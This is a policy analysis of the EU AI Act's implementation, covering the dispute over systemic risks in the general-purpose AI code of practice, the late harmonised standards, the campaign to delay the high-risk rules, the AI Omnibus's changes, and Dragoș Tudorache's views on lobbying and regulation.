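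The biggest dispute over the drafting was about which risks a company must assess. The experts' first draft treated large-scale disinformation and discrimination as systemic risks. The second no longer named disinformation, but kept discrimination and included large-scale manipulation that threatened fundamental rights or democratic values. The third listed risks to democratic processes and fundamental rights only "for potential consideration". Meyer (2025) traced these changes in *Don't water down Europe's AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. In the introduction to the third draft, the experts said they had focused on streamlining, clarifying and simplifying the code (European Commission, 2025).

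Eight of the people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen to object. They were Benifei, who signed first, Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the member states under Spain's Council presidency, and six current and former MEPs from four political groups. Tudorache did not sign, and no reason is public. He is not known to have commented on the code during the drafting or since.

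The negotiators based their case on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which names fundamental rights and society as a whole alongside public health and safety. The Act's preamble also mentions harmful bias, disinformation and damage to democratic processes. The negotiators thought the experts had confused the test for putting a model in the upper tier with the list of risks its provider must assess. A model may enter that tier because of its capabilities, but its provider must then assess every kind of systemic risk in the Act. They compared this with the Digital Services Act, which also requires providers of designated services to assess systemic risks.

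They also argued on constitutional grounds that a code cannot make legal obligations optional, because EU case law reserves the essential rules on a subject for the legislature. They called the attempt "dangerous, undemocratic" and a source of legal uncertainty, and asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did not respect the Act.

The Commission told Meyer that it would reply to the letter in due course and would not take a position until it saw the final draft. No formal reply is known. Schaake was friendlier, saying that the experts had noted the suggestions and looked forward to further discussion. Benifei met the AI Office's experts on the day of the letter and was optimistic afterwards that they would reverse the changes. He thought that American pressure might have contributed to the changes, but that no concession on the code would satisfy the Trump administration.

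The experts had a serious legal argument. The Act's definition requires a systemic risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The letter quotes the definition's list of harms but leaves out those words. In their statement on the final text, the experts who wrote the safety chapter called this requirement the core of the definition. On their reading, bias in sorting job applications may not qualify, since a much weaker model can be just as biased. Personalised manipulation of millions of voters is a better candidate because it may require a very capable model.

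The third draft still went too far in letting companies choose not to look into risks to fundamental rights, because a company cannot know whether such a risk meets the definition until it has looked into it. The negotiators were right about that, though their broader claim that designation settles the matter is less convincing.

Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector wanted the experts to cut more from the code. They called the third draft "encouraging" but insufficient and complained that its reporting duties were too cumbersome, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. The US government's mission to the EU also sent the Commission a letter opposing the code.

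The final text is a compromise. Companies must now consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when they list possible systemic risks. They must draw on examples that include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. But a company can then conclude that one of these risks is not systemic, for instance because it is not specific to highly capable models, and skip the full analysis. Its report to the AI Office must still describe how it identified the risks. Manipulation is treated more strictly, as one of the four compulsory risks, and its definition mentions harm to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

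The negotiators therefore won back the duty to consider these risks, but not the duty to assess all of them in full. Benifei accepted the result. According to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*, he and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, his co-chair on Parliament's working group on the Act, said the experts had struck a balance between industry and civil society despite heavy lobbying. They urged all providers to sign.

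## Late standards and the pressure to delay or weaken the Act

The code of practice covers only general-purpose models. For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the AI Act relies on harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. The EU has regulated products this way since 1985: the law sets short "essential requirements" and the standards supply the technical detail. Most of the AI standards are still unfinished more than a year and a half after their first deadline. That delay gave companies and governments their best argument for postponing the high-risk rules.

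### From a legal duty to a test

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 of the Act requires the vendor to use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and to look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The vendor tests its tool and finds that it shortlists 30 of every 100 men but only 24 of every 100 equally qualified women. The Act doesn't specify whether that gap is acceptable, how many applicants the vendor should have tested, or which other groups it should have compared. A standard can fill in these details. It might specify how to measure the gap, the minimum sample size, and the records the vendor has to keep for inspectors.

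The vendor can use its own method instead of the standard, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law. If it follows the standard, the authorities must presume that it complies and must prove otherwise if they disagree, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This presumption begins only after the Commission has checked the finished standard against the Act and listed it in the EU's Official Journal.

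The Commission has asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity. International standards don't always fit the Act. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, helps an organisation manage its use of AI, but its goals and definitions differ from those of the quality management system the Act requires, so the Commission requested a new standard for quality management.

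That standard, EN 18286, was the first to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it in July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July as the adoption date and 14 October as the date it took effect. Our vendor can use the standard to organise and document its work throughout the product's life, but still has no European standard for testing whether the product is biased.

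The other standards were still in development in October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service keeps up to date. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models. It points developers of these models to the code of practice instead, but following the code does not give them the presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

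### Who writes the standards, and why they are late

Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. Its members come from more than 20 countries and join through their national standards organisations. They include businesses, researchers, consumer groups and NGOs, and all of them have to agree on the text. Commission officials attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they do not write the standards and have no vote.

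The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, when the Act was still under negotiation, and set a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. According to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the committee's presentation to national governments, a second request moved the deadline to August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to start the same month, so companies would have had almost no time to apply the standards even if the committee had delivered on schedule.

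The committee said the standards were late because they are technically complex and the first of their kind, consensus takes time, and many of the experts who joined were new to writing standards. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted measures to speed up the work, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called exceptional. They cut the number of stages before publication and gave the most delayed drafts to a smaller group, according to the law firm CMS. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus.

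Some of the disagreements are political. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) argues that defining fairness in an AI system is not simply a technical matter, and that the companies subject to the rules should not dominate the committee that defines it. Euronews (2025) reported that the group counted 54 company representatives and 24 consultants among the committee's 143 members, or 55%. Civil society had 9%, and Microsoft and IBM had four representatives each.

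Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. In its reply, the European Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and reviewing the results, but described standard-setting as a private, "market driven and consensus-based" activity. It had previously told the group that it held no documents showing which organisations the experts worked for. That is awkward for the Commission because the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

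### The campaign for a pause

Governments were discussing a delay before companies made their best-known appeal for one. At a ministerial meeting in June 2025, Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists. Andrews reported in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* that digital commissioner Henna Virkkunen was open to postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready.

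On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for a "two-year clock-stop". They wanted the pause to cover both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models, which were due to begin the following month (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). Mistral develops such models. ASML, Philips and Siemens mainly make equipment, so the high-risk rules probably mattered more to them.

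The Commission refused the next day. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said, "there is no grace period, there is no pause". But he was referring to the deadlines already in the law, and the IAPP noted that another spokesperson had left "all options" open for the omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws that the Commission was preparing.

Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister whose 2024 report on Europe's economy had shaped the Commission's agenda, made a narrower request in September. He said the Act's first bans had caused no major complications and the code of practice had clarified what model developers had to do, but he wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*).

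In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay along these lines. The high-risk rules would start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028. Parliament and the member states later dropped the link to the standards and made those two deadlines the start dates. Companies therefore know when they must comply, but the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

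### Was the delay justified?

In October 2025, Denmark's digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, argued for delay because companies lacked the right standards and guidelines. She told Agence Europe, "if they can't comply, what's the point?" (from Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*). This is a little too strong, since a company can comply without a standard, but it has to interpret the law for itself and may find out years later that the regulator disagrees. A large manufacturer can pay lawyers and engineers to reduce that risk far more easily than a start-up can.

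*Making digital regulation work* describes a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, based on interviews with 23 European AI providers, including Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The study concluded that the timetable was unrealistic for most organisations, especially smaller ones. Both sponsors represent business interests, so this conclusion is unsurprising, but later delays supported it. CEN and CENELEC had published only one standard by August 2026, although the study had expected most of them by early that year.

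Opponents replied that industry wanted relief from a problem it had caused. More than 50 organisations and academics signed the 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), which called industry "mainly responsible for delaying" the standards. They sent it to three commissioners, including Stéphane Séjourné, whom Tudorache advises.

The letter contains no evidence that companies deliberately slowed the work. Companies and consultancies held most of the seats, and a determined minority can delay a text in a body that works by consensus. But the committee's explanation is also plausible, and the start-ups that most needed the standards had little influence over the timetable. The critics' argument is stronger as a warning about incentives. If late standards lead to late rules, companies that dislike the rules have little reason to hurry.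 The fixed dates in the final law reduce that problem, as long as the EU doesn't move them again.

The case for delay was also much weaker for general-purpose models, whose developers had a code of practice to follow. The Commission refused to delay the rules for these models, and enforcement still began in August 2026.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The European Parliament approved the AI Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

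| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement against general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on sexual deepfake tools | None | 2 December 2026 |

The new ban covers AI systems that create child sexual abuse material, or sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. Providers may not put such a system on the EU market without adequate safeguards against this use. How well the ban works will depend on what regulators accept as adequate. Soares (2026) reports in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that, during the negotiations, researchers at the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe pointed out that the ban also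 requires someone to establish whether the person consented, and warned that checking this could itself create privacy risks.

Some other changes narrow the Act permanently. AI that only assists a user or improves a product's performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component, as long as its failure would not endanger anyone's health or safety. Machinery makers have to follow only their own sector's safety law, which must provide an equivalent level of protection. Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Omnibus, had accepted that overlapping rules were a burden but warned that moving AI rules into sector laws could delay standards there and amount to deregulation.

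The Omnibus gives our hiring software vendor another 16 months to comply. To find out whether its tool disadvantages an ethnic minority, the vendor may need data on applicants' ethnicity, which EU privacy law protects strictly. The Omnibus also lets companies process personal data when strictly necessary to detect and correct harmful bias, even in systems that are not high-risk.

Some critics thought the changes were too small. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and said that Brussels had only gained time. Her criticism is fair for uses such as hiring, where the core duties will apply largely unchanged from December 2027, but less so for machinery and for products outside the narrower definition of a safety component.

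### Systems sold before the deadline

The delay may also have a lasting effect on hiring software. Under Article 111, the high-risk rules do not apply to a system already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption in 2030, but those for private employers can keep it indefinitely. A hiring tool released on 1 December 2027 could therefore be exempt from rules that would cover an identical one released two days later. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, used hiring software as an example when she explained this problem to Soares.

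The exemption was in the original Act, but the Omnibus gives companies an extra 16 months to use it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green MEP, called it a "loophole" and said it encouraged companies to release their riskiest systems early, because those have the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory expected that a large share of the high-risk systems on sale before the deadline would never have to comply.

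The size of that share will depend on what counts as a significant change. Software companies update their products constantly. A vendor that replaces the model behind its ranking tool may well lose the exemption, while one that only fixes bugs probably will not. The risk of losing the exemption gives vendors a reason to leave an old system alone, even when a redesign would make it fairer.

### Tudorache on lobbying and innovation

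Tudorache has made no known public comments on harmonised standards or on postponing the high-risk rules. The Commission proposed the delay while he was working in Séjourné's cabinet, but no public source connects him with the proposal or shows whether he supported it. He has spoken more clearly about the related questions of corporate influence and the cost of regulation.

In the May 2024 One Decision interview, Tudorache challenged anyone to show him which part of the text was a win for big technology companies. He said the developers of the largest models had tried to avoid any obligations and "did not win that battle no matter how hard they lobbied". The campaigner Sarah Chander, whose criticism had prompted the question, argued that companies had used talk of AI's public benefits to hide their financial interest in weaker rules.

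Tudorache's answer has held up fairly well for general-purpose models, since the duties on them survived the 2025 campaign. But Corporate Europe Observatory has a plausible answer to his challenge in the Act's articles on standards, which leave difficult questions about fundamental rights to a committee where companies and consultancies hold most of the seats. The EU had used the same method for other products for decades, so it is harder to call this a concession that big technology companies won, but it still gives them a second chance to influence the rules after the vote.

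The Omnibus came two years after Parliament approved the Act. It shows that lobbying continued after the vote, but not that Tudorache was wrong about the text Parliament approved. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that 69% of the Commission meetings they analysed for 2025 were with business groups and 16% with NGOs, according to Soares. Those figures show who had access, but not which changes they obtained. The most prominent companies behind the July letter were European manufacturers, so the delay was not simply a victory for US technology companies.

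In May 2026, less than four weeks before Parliament voted on the Omnibus, Tudorache defended regulation to the Romanian teenagers. He said strict rules on brakes, seat belts and emissions had not stopped carmakers from innovating, and that the same was true of aviation and medicines. According to Burcă, people board a plane or drive at more than 100 kilometres an hour because they trust the rules behind the product.

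The comparison is a good answer to the claim that regulation and innovation are incompatible, but it does not settle whether the AI Act's particular requirements are worth their cost, which was closer to Draghi's concern. It also shows why the missing standards matter. A carmaker knows which tests its brakes have to pass, while our vendor does not yet know how European standards will require it to test for bias.

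Tudorache also told the teenagers that people should feel safer in Europe because algorithms on its market "come with certain guarantees", whatever the sector. His main examples were recruitment and bank loans, both high-risk uses under the Act. The guarantees for those uses had not started to apply when he spoke, and the Omnibus has since delayed them to December 2027. Until then, an applicant who suspects that biased software rejected them must rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.
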